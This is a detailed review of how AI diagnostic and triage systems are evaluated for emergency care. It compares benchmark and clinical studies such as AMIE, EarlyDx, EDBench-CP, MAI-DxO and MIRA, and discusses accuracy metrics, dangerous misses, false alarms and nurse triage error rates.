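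Other researchers keep these patients in their studies and use the treating doctor's opinion as the reference. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did this to test AMIE, a Google chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. At a primary care practice of the same Boston hospital, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Eight weeks later, three internists read the charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient.

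AMIE listed the reference diagnosis first for 56% of the patients, among its first three for 75%, and among its first seven for 90%. But no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Many of their complaints probably cleared up by themselves, so the reference was usually a clinician's best guess.

AMIE could also have influenced the guess. The clinicians had received the chat, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment, though some said they had no chance to read it. If a clinician adopted AMIE's suggestion, AMIE would later have looked correct. AMIE scored a little higher on unconfirmed diagnoses than on confirmed ones, but the difference could easily be chance. Its accuracy was also high on the confirmed ones, so this problem does not explain most of the result.

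Using a clinician's opinion as the standard can also mark a system wrong when it made no error. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, a comment on another urgent-care study, points out that two reasonable approaches to the same patient may count as a disagreement.

### Patients who never enter the test

AMIE's patients were also much less likely to be in danger than emergency-department patients. Patients could take part only if they had a single complaint that the clinic's triage staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The researchers also excluded patients who were known to be pregnant, had a mental-health complaint, did not have English as their primary language or had no laptop or desktop computer. During the eight months of the study, the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits.

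A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. None had to, and Google Research highlights the zero "safety stops" in its summary of the study. But even if the true rate of stops were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 chats. The physicians also stepped in three times without stopping the chat, including once to rule out a possible emergency by asking more about the symptoms and once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care.

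Screening and supervising patients was right for a first study of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that AMIE's ability to deal safely with a real patient who needs emergency care "remains unstudied". The results therefore support further trials in primary care, but an emergency department cannot use them to estimate how many heart attacks AMIE would miss.

A telemedicine study by Saenz and colleagues used a different kind of filter, based on the system's confidence. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the first diagnosis of the autonomous primary care system matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a preset threshold. In the encounters below the threshold, which that figure excludes, the two diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time.

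An earlier step had excluded patients with unclear problems before this filter. An encounter qualified only if it concerned a single problem and the clinician had a fairly definite diagnosis. Encounters that ended with a broad, openly uncertain list of possibilities did not qualify, and in an emergency department these would include many of the patients doctors worry about most.

A confidence filter is a sensible safety feature if a clinician sees everyone the system is unsure about. It worked fairly well in this study, catching 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. But such a filter can fail. In the clinic study, AMIE's confidence had no clear relation to its accuracy and rose as a chat went on whether or not its final list was right.

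Even a perfectly calibrated confidence level may measure the wrong thing. A system may correctly assign a 95% probability to a strained muscle, but if pulmonary embolism makes up most of the remaining 5%, the patient still needs a test. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the important measure is the system's confidence that it has excluded the dangerous alternatives.

The clinic and telemedicine studies left out patients who were clearly sick or hard to diagnose. The *Science* study and EarlyDx left out everyone who went home. An emergency physician's hardest task is to tell these groups apart, and none of the four samples contains both.

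### Six dangerous conditions in EarlyDx

Li and colleagues ranked the systems on all diagnoses and then, unlike most benchmark builders, scored the same answers again on six time-critical conditions: heart attack, sepsis, stroke, pulmonary embolism, bleeding inside the skull and bleeding in the gut.

The study used two measures, recall and precision. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the recorded diagnoses that the system made. Precision is the share of the system's diagnoses that were in the record. The overall score, F1, combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The overall ranking used only the diagnoses with direct evidence at admission.

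The researchers tested several general-purpose LLMs as they were. They also took Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, and trained it on 113,814 of the visits. For comparison, a clinician diagnosed 1,000 patients from the same text. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall and precision:

| | Overall F1 | Recall, six conditions | Precision, six conditions | False alarms for every 100 patients with one of the conditions |
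|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the benchmark | 0.51 | 54% | 78% | About 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 | 75% | 25–28% | 190–225 |
| Clinician | 0.31 | 78% | 44% | About 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.28 | 85% | 25–28% | 220–255 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.25 | 70% | 25–28% | 180–210 |

The small model ranked first overall by a wide margin, yet it missed 46% of the patients with a dangerous condition. Claude missed the fewest of these patients but ranked near the bottom. A hospital that chose its system by F1 would have picked the one most likely to miss a dangerous condition such as a heart attack.

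No system matched the clinician's balance of 78% recall and 44% precision. GPT-5.5 and Nemotron found fewer of the dangerous conditions than the clinician and raised about twice as many false alarms, so they did worse however one weighs the two errors. For every 100 patients with a dangerous condition, the clinician found 24 more than the small model did but raised about 84 more false alarms. Almost any emergency physician would accept 3.5 more false alarms for each extra patient found.

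The comparison between Claude and the clinician is closer. Claude found seven more patients in every 100 and raised 120 to 155 more false alarms, or 17 to 22 for each extra patient found. The two do about equally well if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and Claude does better if it is 50 times as bad.

The false alarms are also less serious than they look. In this benchmark, a false alarm is any mention of a dangerous condition that is missing from the bill. If a doctor suspects a lung clot and a scan rules it out, the bill will not mention the clot, and the benchmark counts a false alarm against a system that reasonably suspected it too.

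These figures are rough. The clinician and two of the general-purpose models answered only a sample of the cases. Of 200 randomly chosen visits, Claude flagged 46, and the record listed one of the six conditions in 14. With 14 patients, finding one more or one fewer changes recall by seven percentage points. One clinician cannot represent all emergency physicians, and this one worked without seeing the patients.

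The small model gave only about 1.2 diagnoses per visit because it was trained on recorded diagnoses, which average about 1.4. Li and colleagues explain that this kind of training "rewards silence wherever confirmation is absent". When they counted only dangerous conditions that already had direct evidence at admission, the model found 85%, more than any other system. Many of the patients it missed were therefore still waiting for the result that would confirm the diagnosis. An early warning would help these patients most, because once a scan has shown bleeding, doctors have little need for an AI to point it out.

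Some of the cases were close to that already. In one example the researchers print in full, the patient's recorded complaint is "SAH, Transfer". SAH is the usual abbreviation for subarachnoid hemorrhage, the reference diagnosis. Across the benchmark, 43% of the directly supported diagnoses appeared in the text that the systems read. All the AI systems did worse when the text did not name the diagnosis, but the clinician did about equally well either way.

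Claude has the opposite problem. It named 5.78 diagnoses per visit against 1.43 in the record, so even a list of that length that included every recorded diagnosis would have a precision of only 25%. F1 penalizes long lists, which some of the rubrics in the *Science* study rewarded. When the researchers cut every list to five answers and measured only recall, Claude came first with 0.81, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.77 and the small model with 0.54. This reversed the F1 ranking, although the models' answers were the same.

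These results only partly fit the argument that LLMs ignore unlikely dangers. The general-purpose models raised too many alarms about deadly diseases, and the model that raised too few had learned to do so from hospital records. But Sivanathan and colleagues are mainly concerned with patients who leave out important details, whereas these models read fairly full records. A model that is too cautious with a full record may still not be cautious enough when a patient says little.

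### What accuracy is good for

Measuring accuracy takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Once the answers exist, a program can score thousands of cases overnight. When Li and colleagues had a second LLM repeat their scoring, it counted the same number of matches in 89.7% of cases, and a manual check of 100 cases found agreement in 94%. Measuring harm takes much longer, because someone has to find out what happened to the patients or what would have happened if doctors had followed the advice.

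A harm score also depends on how bad each error is, which people disagree about. Gabriel and Olawuyi tried three sets of severity weights, and a different system scored best under each. A company could choose whichever weights favored its product. Accuracy avoids the disagreement over severity, although a company can still choose a favorable list length or leave out the difficult patients.

These advantages help explain why researchers still rely on it. In September, months after the *Science* study appeared, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) still compared a system called Doctorina with physicians mainly by agreement on the first diagnosis. It treated patient management as exploratory.

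Accuracy often rises with safety, because a system with little medical knowledge will be bad at recognizing dangerous diseases as well as harmless ones. In the Nigerian test, the least accurate model also did worst with emergencies. Its advice for 77 of the 100 patients who needed to go to hospital immediately was that they could go later that day. In the Boston benchmark, three small models built for medicine had overall scores between 0.17 and 0.32, and other systems had higher recall and precision for the six dangerous conditions. Very low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a system.

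The two rankings should agree when one system is better at telling sick patients from well ones. A hypothetical system C misses one of the 50 dangerous conditions, sends 40 patients for a needless work-up and names the harmless cause correctly in 780. Its accuracy is 82.9%, higher than A's, and it does less harm than either A or B however heavily a miss is weighted.

Accuracy and safety should also be higher in the same system when two systems raise the alarm equally often. If each flags 300 of the 1,000 patients, the one that finds more of the 50 dangerous conditions must also raise fewer false alarms. It will be both safer and more accurate, provided it is about as good at naming harmless causes.

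A flags 80 patients and B flags 298, so much of the difference in their accuracy may come from how readily they flag patients. A's developers could lower its probability threshold for flagging a patient until it also flagged 298. It might then find more or fewer than 48 of the dangerous conditions, and a score of 79.0% is not enough to work out which.

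## Do AI systems find dangerous conditions when they must gather the evidence?

The systems in EarlyDx and the *Science* study only had to read the evidence. Nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask each patient, which tests to order and when to stop. In an emergency department, those decisions are much of the work. For example, the 58-year-old woman's second troponin test could have revealed a heart attack only because someone ordered it after the first came back normal.

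A finished record also contains clues about which diseases the doctors suspected. A system that starts from the patient's complaint has to decide which diseases to consider. It may order the wrong test, stop too early, or keep testing for a condition whose probability is already below the test threshold.

Hager and colleagues took an early step towards testing this in 2024 with MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark made from 2,400 hospital records. An LLM had to request examination findings, blood results and scans before it could see them. But every patient had appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis, so no model had to tell a dangerous illness from a harmless one. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for a smaller but broader test. It reports that Hager and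 colleagues concluded the models were too unreliable to manage complex cases on their own.

### Chest pain, one test at a time

In November, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, introduced EDBench-CP, which comes closer to emergency work. They built it from 9,302 real chest-pain visits to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that also supplied the patients for EarlyDx and the *Science* study. Each visit becomes a task for an agent, meaning an LLM that chooses its own next action:

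1. The agent reads the triage record and the history that a clinician could have written down on arrival.
2. It requests one piece of evidence at a time. The examination and vital signs are free. An ECG costs $15, a chest X-ray $33, a blood draw $45 and a CT angiogram of the chest $281, roughly what the US Medicare program pays.
3. The software returns the patient's real result. If the hospital never did the test, the software replies that there is no result and charges for it anyway.
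4. By the 20th step at the latest, the agent must name a main diagnosis and any secondary ones in its own words.
5. A second LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compares the answer with the diagnosis at discharge and gives it 1 to 5 points.

An answer earns 4 or 5 points if its main diagnosis is the cause of the chest pain. It earns 3 if the cause appears only as a secondary diagnosis or if the agent confuses two forms of the same disease. A wrong answer earns 2 points if the treatment would be similar. It earns 1 if the treatment would be different or if the agent never mentions a time-critical disease that the patient had. A "dangerous miss" is a score of 1 or 2 for a patient with a heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, collapsed lung or cardiac tamponade (fluid squeezing the heart).

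One of the patients is a 55-year-old man with a pulse of 124 and three weeks of chest pain on walking. His ECG is abnormal but inconclusive, and his first troponin is normal. His D-dimer, from the same blood draw, is about four times the upper limit of normal, and a CT angiogram shows clots in every lobe of his lungs. An agent that stops after the ECG and blood draw spends $60 and may miss the clots, while adding only the scan brings the total to $341.

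Unlike EarlyDx, EDBench-CP includes patients whose chest pain had no identified cause. "Chest pain" is the most common main diagnosis, at 7.4%, and the grader accepts an answer such as "non-cardiac chest pain" for those patients. But the benchmark includes only admitted patients, so it still cannot test whether an agent would recognize someone who could safely go home.

### How many dangerous diagnoses did the agents miss?

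Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 400 of the visits. They chose the visits to cover many kinds of diagnosis, so 139 of the 400 patients (35%) had a time-critical diagnosis, compared with 16% in the full set.

| Model | Mean score | Dangerous misses among 139 patients | Median cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 42 (30.2%) | $105 |
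| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 34 (24.5%) | $374 |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 36 (25.9%) | $420 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 48 (34.5%) | $332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 49 (35.3%) | $341 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 55 (39.6%) | $328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 52 (37.4%) | $425 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 56 (40.3%) | $419 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 50 (36.0%) | $389 |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 63 (45.3%) | $326 |

Even the best-scoring model named the cause as its main diagnosis in about half of the visits. It also missed eight more of the dangerous diagnoses than the second-place model, so a hospital that chose by score might have picked the less safe model.

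That gap could easily be chance. If the two models had assessed separate groups of 139 patients, the margin of error would run from about 5 percentage points in favor of Qwen3.8-27B to 16 points in favor of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The margin is probably somewhat narrower because they assessed the same patients. But in a later comparison on 307 of the visits, in which the models were also given the ECG tracings, the gap shrank to about three patients. The first model's 0.08-point lead in the mean score is no more certain.

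Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not imply safety. Their results support this only weakly, because the two rankings are quite similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). Some of that agreement is built in, since every dangerous miss also lowers the mean score.

A bigger weakness is that the miss rate does not count false alarms. An agent could avoid nearly every dangerous miss by listing all five conditions as secondary diagnoses for every patient, because a correct secondary diagnosis earns 3 points. The EarlyDx comparison between Claude and the clinician depended on false alarms, and EDBench-CP has no equivalent.

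The dangerous-miss rate seems fairly reliable. When a physician and two versions of the AI grader scored the same 400 answers, the share they marked correct varied by up to 12.5 percentage points, but the dangerous-miss rate varied by only 2.2. However, Qwen3.8-27B may have had a small advantage, because the researchers used it to rewrite the patients' histories and adjusted the grading rules by comparing the grader's scores for its answers with a physician's.

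### Why the agents missed them

An agent can fail because it orders the wrong tests or because it misreads the right ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues also gave each model only the arrival information, and then all the evidence at once. They calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent achieved when it chose its own tests:

share achieved = (score when choosing tests − score on arrival information) / (score with all evidence − score on arrival information)

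A model that scored 2 with only the arrival information, 3 when choosing its own tests and 4 with all the evidence would have achieved half of the possible improvement. Most models achieved between 40% and 80%. Qwen3.8-27B achieved 74%, but Gemma-4-31B achieved only 27%. Gemma scored about as well as the best models when it had all the evidence, so it could interpret test results but was poor at choosing which tests to order.

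In 45% of the visits in which an agent failed, the same model also failed when given the complete record, so choosing better tests would not fix every failure.

Agents often base a diagnosis on a single result. When they missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of the three available troponin results. Another $45 blood draw might have shown the level rising. More generally, Sivanathan and colleagues describe how a system that always asks the most informative question next can still do badly when no single answer is decisive.

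Other agents took a normal troponin as proof that nothing dangerous was wrong, and never ordered the scan that would have revealed a clot or a torn aorta. Across all ten models, agents ordered a CT angiogram in 77% of their attempts at pulmonary embolism cases. They made the correct diagnosis in 84% of those attempts, compared with 44% of attempts without the scan.

For the 16 patients with an aortic dissection or aneurysm, Qwen3.8-27B spent a median of $193, so it cannot have ordered the $281 scan for at least half of them. This makes its low cost look less impressive. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B spent about $240 more per patient on average. If its lower miss rate is real, it spent roughly $12,000 more for each additional dangerous diagnosis it found in this sample. Many hospitals would consider that good value, though this figure does not include harm from the extra scans.

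The benchmark causes some of the failures. It can only replay what the hospital did, so an agent that orders a sensible test the doctors skipped learns only that they skipped it. In 211 of 4,000 attempts, agents asked for something the software does not offer. Most often they asked to wait and repeat a measurement, call a specialist or start treatment, all of which are normal in an emergency department.

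### Emergency physicians on the same cases

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, worked through the same visits. Wu and colleagues discarded answers that took less than 30 seconds or involved no tests, which left 307 answers. The physicians' mean score was 2.70, and they typically spent $613 per patient. They missed 33.6% of the dangerous diagnoses, a larger share than five of the nine models in this comparison.

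This is weak evidence that the models are safer than emergency physicians. The physicians read machine translations in unfamiliar software, and each saw a different set of patients. Their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%.

The benchmark seems much harder than treating the same patients in person. Physicians who took the test missed a third of its dangerous diagnoses, whereas American emergency departments initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks. Some records lack the decisive evidence, such as what a doctor noticed at the bedside or what another hospital had found. The benchmark can therefore help compare agents, but a model that misses 24% of the dangerous diagnoses in it would not necessarily miss the same share in a hospital.

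### Microsoft's system and an agent that talks to patients

All ten models could run on a single server with four graphics processors, and none was a leading proprietary model. Stronger models would probably choose tests better. In EarlyDx, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed fewer dangerous conditions than the small trained model, though they raised more false alarms.

Two other agents have attracted more attention. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses an LLM to simulate a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and choose the next test. MIRA, which Ferber and colleagues published in *Nature* in June, works inside a copy of a hospital's record system and plans with o1-preview, the older OpenAI model from the *Science* study.

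| | MAI-DxO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a separate emergency set | 574 emergency patients admitted to Beth Israel Deaconess with one of eight diagnoses |
| Task | Request the history and test results from another LLM, while keeping costs down | Question a simulated patient, order tests, prescribe drugs, book procedures and arrange admission |
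| Correct diagnosis | 83% of the difficult cases, 80% of the emergency set | 88.9% |
| Doctors | Less than half as accurate on complex cases | On 311 of the cases, 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a mixed group of six; MIRA scored 87.8% |
| Left out | Real consultations and what happened to patients afterwards | Patients whom the emergency team had first admitted with a quite different diagnosis |

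*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the method behind MAI-DxO. King and Nori (2025) announced the system in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* and reported an accuracy of up to 85%, more than four times that of experienced physicians. *Science* published a paper on the system on October 22, 2026, with newer results, which EconoTimes covered in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The lead over doctors had fallen to "more than twice", according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system's score had barely changed, so the doctors in the newer comparison probably did much better than the first group.

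The emergency cases make MAI-DxO's results more relevant to emergency departments than the puzzle cases alone would. But an accuracy of 80% does not show whether the patients it misdiagnosed had strained muscles or torn aortas. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

MIRA is the more complete simulation because it has to question a patient before it orders anything. An LLM plays the patient and answers from the history in the discharge notes. Ferber and colleagues checked 933 of these conversations and found none in which the simulated patient gave away the diagnosis. MIRA requested about half of the blood tests the hospital had done, compared with 28% for the board-certified physicians, but the physicians ordered slightly more scans.

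The choice of patients limits the result more than the simulation does. Ferber and colleagues kept only admissions in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the final one, so that the first day's results would be enough to make the diagnosis. This excluded patients whose disease the emergency team had missed, who are the people an AI agent could help most. Sivanathan and colleagues raise the related objection that the simulated patient answered from histories clinicians had already taken and tidied.

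None of the eight diagnoses was a heart attack, a stroke or an aortic dissection. The only one on the guideline's list of dangerous causes of chest pain was pulmonary embolism, which 90 patients had (Kather 2026, supplement). MIRA did about as well as the doctors on those cases. The doctors worked in Germany, which has no separate specialty of emergency medicine.

In a smaller test, Ferber and colleagues examined whether a version of MIRA could decide which of 80 patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism needed hospital admission. MIRA admitted all 38 who needed it and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Unlike the main test, this one included both groups, and MIRA's only errors were unnecessary admissions, which are safer than missed ones. However, with only 38 patients who needed admission, even a true miss rate of about 8% could produce no misses.

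### When the patient leaves things out

Real patients often don't mention the detail that matters. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) tested what LLMs do with incomplete histories, using artificial headache consultations. Each patient had one of 33 diagnoses, from migraine to subarachnoid hemorrhage, with each diagnosis used roughly equally often. An LLM played the patient while a simulated doctor asked scripted questions. Some transcripts covered all 40 clinical features on the researchers' list, and others covered as few as eight.

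OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts but could not ask their own questions. For each of three tests (a CT scan, an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture), they could recommend it, advise against it or answer that it was too early to decide. They also had to choose how soon the patient should see someone.

| GPT-5.2 | All 40 features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% |
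| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 |
| Emergencies directed to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% |

With a full history, GPT-5.2 included the right diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. With only eight features, it should have identified the information as insufficient far more often. Its list of diagnoses did not get longer, and it advised routine care or self-care for about 18 of 42 patients with emergencies such as meningitis. GPT-5-mini did worse, giving such advice to 54.8%. Across all the transcripts, GPT-5.2's advice was unsafe for 23.5% of women and 7.3% of men with emergencies.

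The test of urgency was a little unfair because the models could not choose to ask more questions. But they could have recommended an urgent appointment, and when they considered tests, they could defer but rarely did.

More alarmingly, Auger and Scott report that when histories were sparse, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in 100% of the subarachnoid hemorrhage cases where one is typically indicated, even when they had listed the hemorrhage as a possibility. The margins of error imply only about 16 such cases across all levels of detail in the histories, so the 100% comes from a handful of patients at most.

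Auger and Scott argue that doctors become more cautious when they know little. Emergency physicians learn to work this way, but no doctor read these transcripts, so the study cannot show how much better one would have done. A doctor who had only the patient's eight answers might also think of migraine if those answers happened to contain no warning sign, but a doctor in an emergency department can ask more questions.

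### Using new evidence

More information does not help if a system gives it too little weight. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) had six LLMs read conversations between nurses and patients one section at a time and assign triage levels as they went. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, with large errors counting for more than small ones.

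The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record, and all of them scored lower when given the conversations. The later sections of the conversations hardly raised scores above those from the first four turns, in which the patient states the complaint, and deleting later turns made almost no difference.

The researchers then let each model decide when it had heard enough. On 50 conversations, most models committed themselves within the first half, while three clinicians tended to wait longer:

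| | Agreement with the correct triage level |
|---|---|
| Three clinicians | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best model | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 |

When asked to pick out warning signs from the later information, Claude and GPT-5.5 found more of them in the sicker patients, so the models had not simply overlooked that information. But the four open-weight models gave the correct level less probability as the conversation went on, typically ending at between a half and a sixth of the starting value.

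Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which usually means relying too heavily on the first information one receives. Their results suggest that the models instead rely on the complaint wherever it comes, because the final scores returned to normal when the researchers moved it to the end of the conversation. The clinicians' near-perfect scores also call for some caution, since an LLM wrote those conversations from cases with a known triage level, and real ones may be less clear. But the models also gained little from later turns in conversations written by clinicians.

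The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning for the main tests. Switching it on did not help Claude or GPT-5.5, so longer reasoning is not an obvious solution.

In a 2025 study, McCoy and colleagues directly tested how well AI models revise their judgments when given new facts. According to Sivanathan and colleagues, leading models did worse than attending physicians and were systematically overconfident. They also rarely chose the answer that a new fact made no difference, which is sometimes correct. A fact that is equally common in people with and without a disease should not change the probability of that disease. For example, a headache becomes more worrying if the patient adds that it reached full force within a minute, but not if he adds that he works in an office.

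The models in the triage study changed their answers too little, and those in McCoy's study often changed theirs when they should not have. These faults are compatible, because in both studies the models gave evidence the wrong weight.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite the MediQ benchmark, in which prompting models to gather more history lowered their accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A planned interview seems to work better. They also describe SymptomAI, a randomized study of 13,917 people. In that study, AI agents that asked a systematic set of questions about symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than agents that let the user lead the conversation. The systematic agents' lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations.

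SymptomAI covered everyday illness, so its results do not show that a structured interview catches rare emergencies. But such an interview resembles Pines's advice to ask everyone with back pain the same questions about warning signs. An agent with a fixed list of questions for headaches would ask every patient how quickly the pain reached its peak, including those who would not think to mention it.

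## How well does AI judge how urgently a patient needs care?

Emergency department staff have to decide how long a patient can wait, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. An AI system can get the urgency right without getting the diagnosis right, and vice versa. Suppose a 70-year-old woman arrives with a fever, new confusion and falling blood pressure, and later turns out to have a kidney infection that has spread to her blood. If a system answered "pneumonia, treat immediately", it would be wrong about the source of the infection, but she would get fluids and antibiotics within minutes. If it answered "kidney infection, see a doctor tomorrow", the diagnosis would be right, but she might die because treatment was delayed.

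A diagnostic benchmark would give the second system the higher score. To test judgments of urgency directly, researchers need a different standard for the right answer. They mostly use the triage level a nurse chose or what happened to the patient afterwards.

### The nurse's level or the patient's outcome

*Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a study that used the first standard. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had an AI model judge from the clinical notes of 251,000 adult emergency visits how urgently patients needed treatment, and compared its judgments with the patients' ESI levels.

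Most American emergency departments record an ESI level for their patients, so it is easy to test whether a system assigns the same levels as the nurses. But a system can get a perfect score only by repeating every mistake the nurses made. Suppose 100 patients need critical treatment, and nurses give 66 of them a high-urgency level. A better system gives a high level to the same 66 and to 24 of the other 34. It identifies 90 of the 100 patients but agrees with the nurses on only 76.

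Levels 3 to 5 depend on the resources a patient is expected to need. They take little account of the risk of a bad outcome, according to ACEP Now's *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023). A model that learns to tell level 3 from level 4 therefore learns mainly to predict blood tests and scans.

The second standard is whether the patient later needed intensive care or emergency surgery, or died. This doesn't depend on the nurse's opinion, but good triage can prevent these outcomes. The patient unconscious from low blood sugar was an emergency, but if staff treat him at once and he goes home, he counts as a false alarm under this standard. Other patients get worse in ways that no one could have foreseen when they arrived.

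Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* that triage has no gold standard for whether each patient was given the right level. Still, patient outcomes are a better test of whether a system recognizes danger than agreement with nurses is. Deterioration that no one could have foreseen lowers every system's score on outcomes, but a system can score lower on agreement because it is safer than the nurses.

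### How often do nurses misjudge urgency?

The largest study of human triage judged triage levels by a mixture of treatments and outcomes. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on which later events would show that a patient had been rated not urgent enough (under-triaged) or too urgent (over-triaged). For example, a level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they later needed a breathing tube, and as over-triaged if they needed fewer than two kinds of resource. Software then applied these rules to every record.

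| Triage decision | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,601,916 | 67.8% |
| Over-triage | 1,537,129 | 28.9% |
| Over-triage of a patient at level 2 or 3 who needed no resources at all | 373,958 | 7.0% |
| Under-triage | 176,131 | 3.3% |
| Under-triage that the researchers considered meaningful, mostly critical treatment for a patient at level 3 or 4 | 57,794 | 1.1% |

Nurses over-triaged almost nine patients for every one they under-triaged, and over-triage is the error an emergency department should prefer. But the 3.3% under-triage rate makes triage look safer than it is, because most patients were never in danger. Only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment were given level 1 or 2. The other third were given middle or low levels, including some stroke patients who needed a clot-dissolving drug but were given level 4.

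In the study, 60.9% of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention within an hour or had a similarly grave start to their visit were under-triaged. This figure looks worse than it is, because most of those under-triaged were assigned level 2, and departments see such patients within minutes. Only 14.1% of the whole group were assigned level 3, 4 or 5.

Low blood sugar was a common reason for serious errors. Nearly 12,000 under-triaged patients at level 3 received concentrated glucose, and more than half of them were taking insulin or a related diabetes drug. A warning on the triage screen for patients who take these drugs might catch many of these cases without AI.

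The researchers measured the nurses against perfect advance knowledge of what each patient would need, so no nurse or machine could reach 100%. Rates of under-triage varied threefold between the 21 departments. The nurses used the fourth version of the ESI, and its owners published a fifth in 2023 with clearer instructions for levels 1 and 2. The nurses' rates are a useful baseline for AI, but a fair comparison would need the nurses and the AI to assess the same patients by the same rules.

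### Tools for the triage nurse

One study compared nurses with a model at predicting hospital admission rather than urgency. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), nurses at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted, and a machine-learning model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits did the same. Over 46,912 visits in September and October 2024, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and the model 70.8%.

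Predicting admission helps a hospital prepare beds, but it is a poor substitute for judging urgency. Someone with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted but can often wait an hour for a doctor, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline immediately but may go home the same evening.

The broadest evidence on critical illness itself is a review that Ashour and El-Banna published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in October 2026. They found 27 studies of AI or remote triage and could combine four that tested whether a model predicted critical care or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUC was 0.874.

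AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1, so at 0.874 the system ranks about seven in eight of these pairs correctly.

To use the ranking, a hospital must choose a risk score above which staff respond, and the AUC is the same whichever threshold it chooses. The next table shows three thresholds for one hypothetical system with an AUC of 0.874. It assumes 10,000 visits, 100 of them by critically ill patients, and risk scores that follow bell curves of equal width for those patients and for the rest.

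| Threshold | Critically ill patients found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | About 520 |
| Medium | 79 | 21 | About 2,070 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | About 5,050 |

At the low threshold, half the waiting room would count as urgent, so the label would be useless. A hospital that read only the AUC would not know which of these rows described the tool it was buying.

Ashour and El-Banna modeled the trade-off. Under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, there would be three or four more false alarms for each additional critical illness caught. In the worst combination, there would be ten. Either ratio would be worth accepting if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. In the Californian study,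 meaningful under-triage affected about 109 patients per 10,000 visits. The definitions differ, but preventing 12 to 38 misses would plausibly reduce that number by between a tenth and a third.

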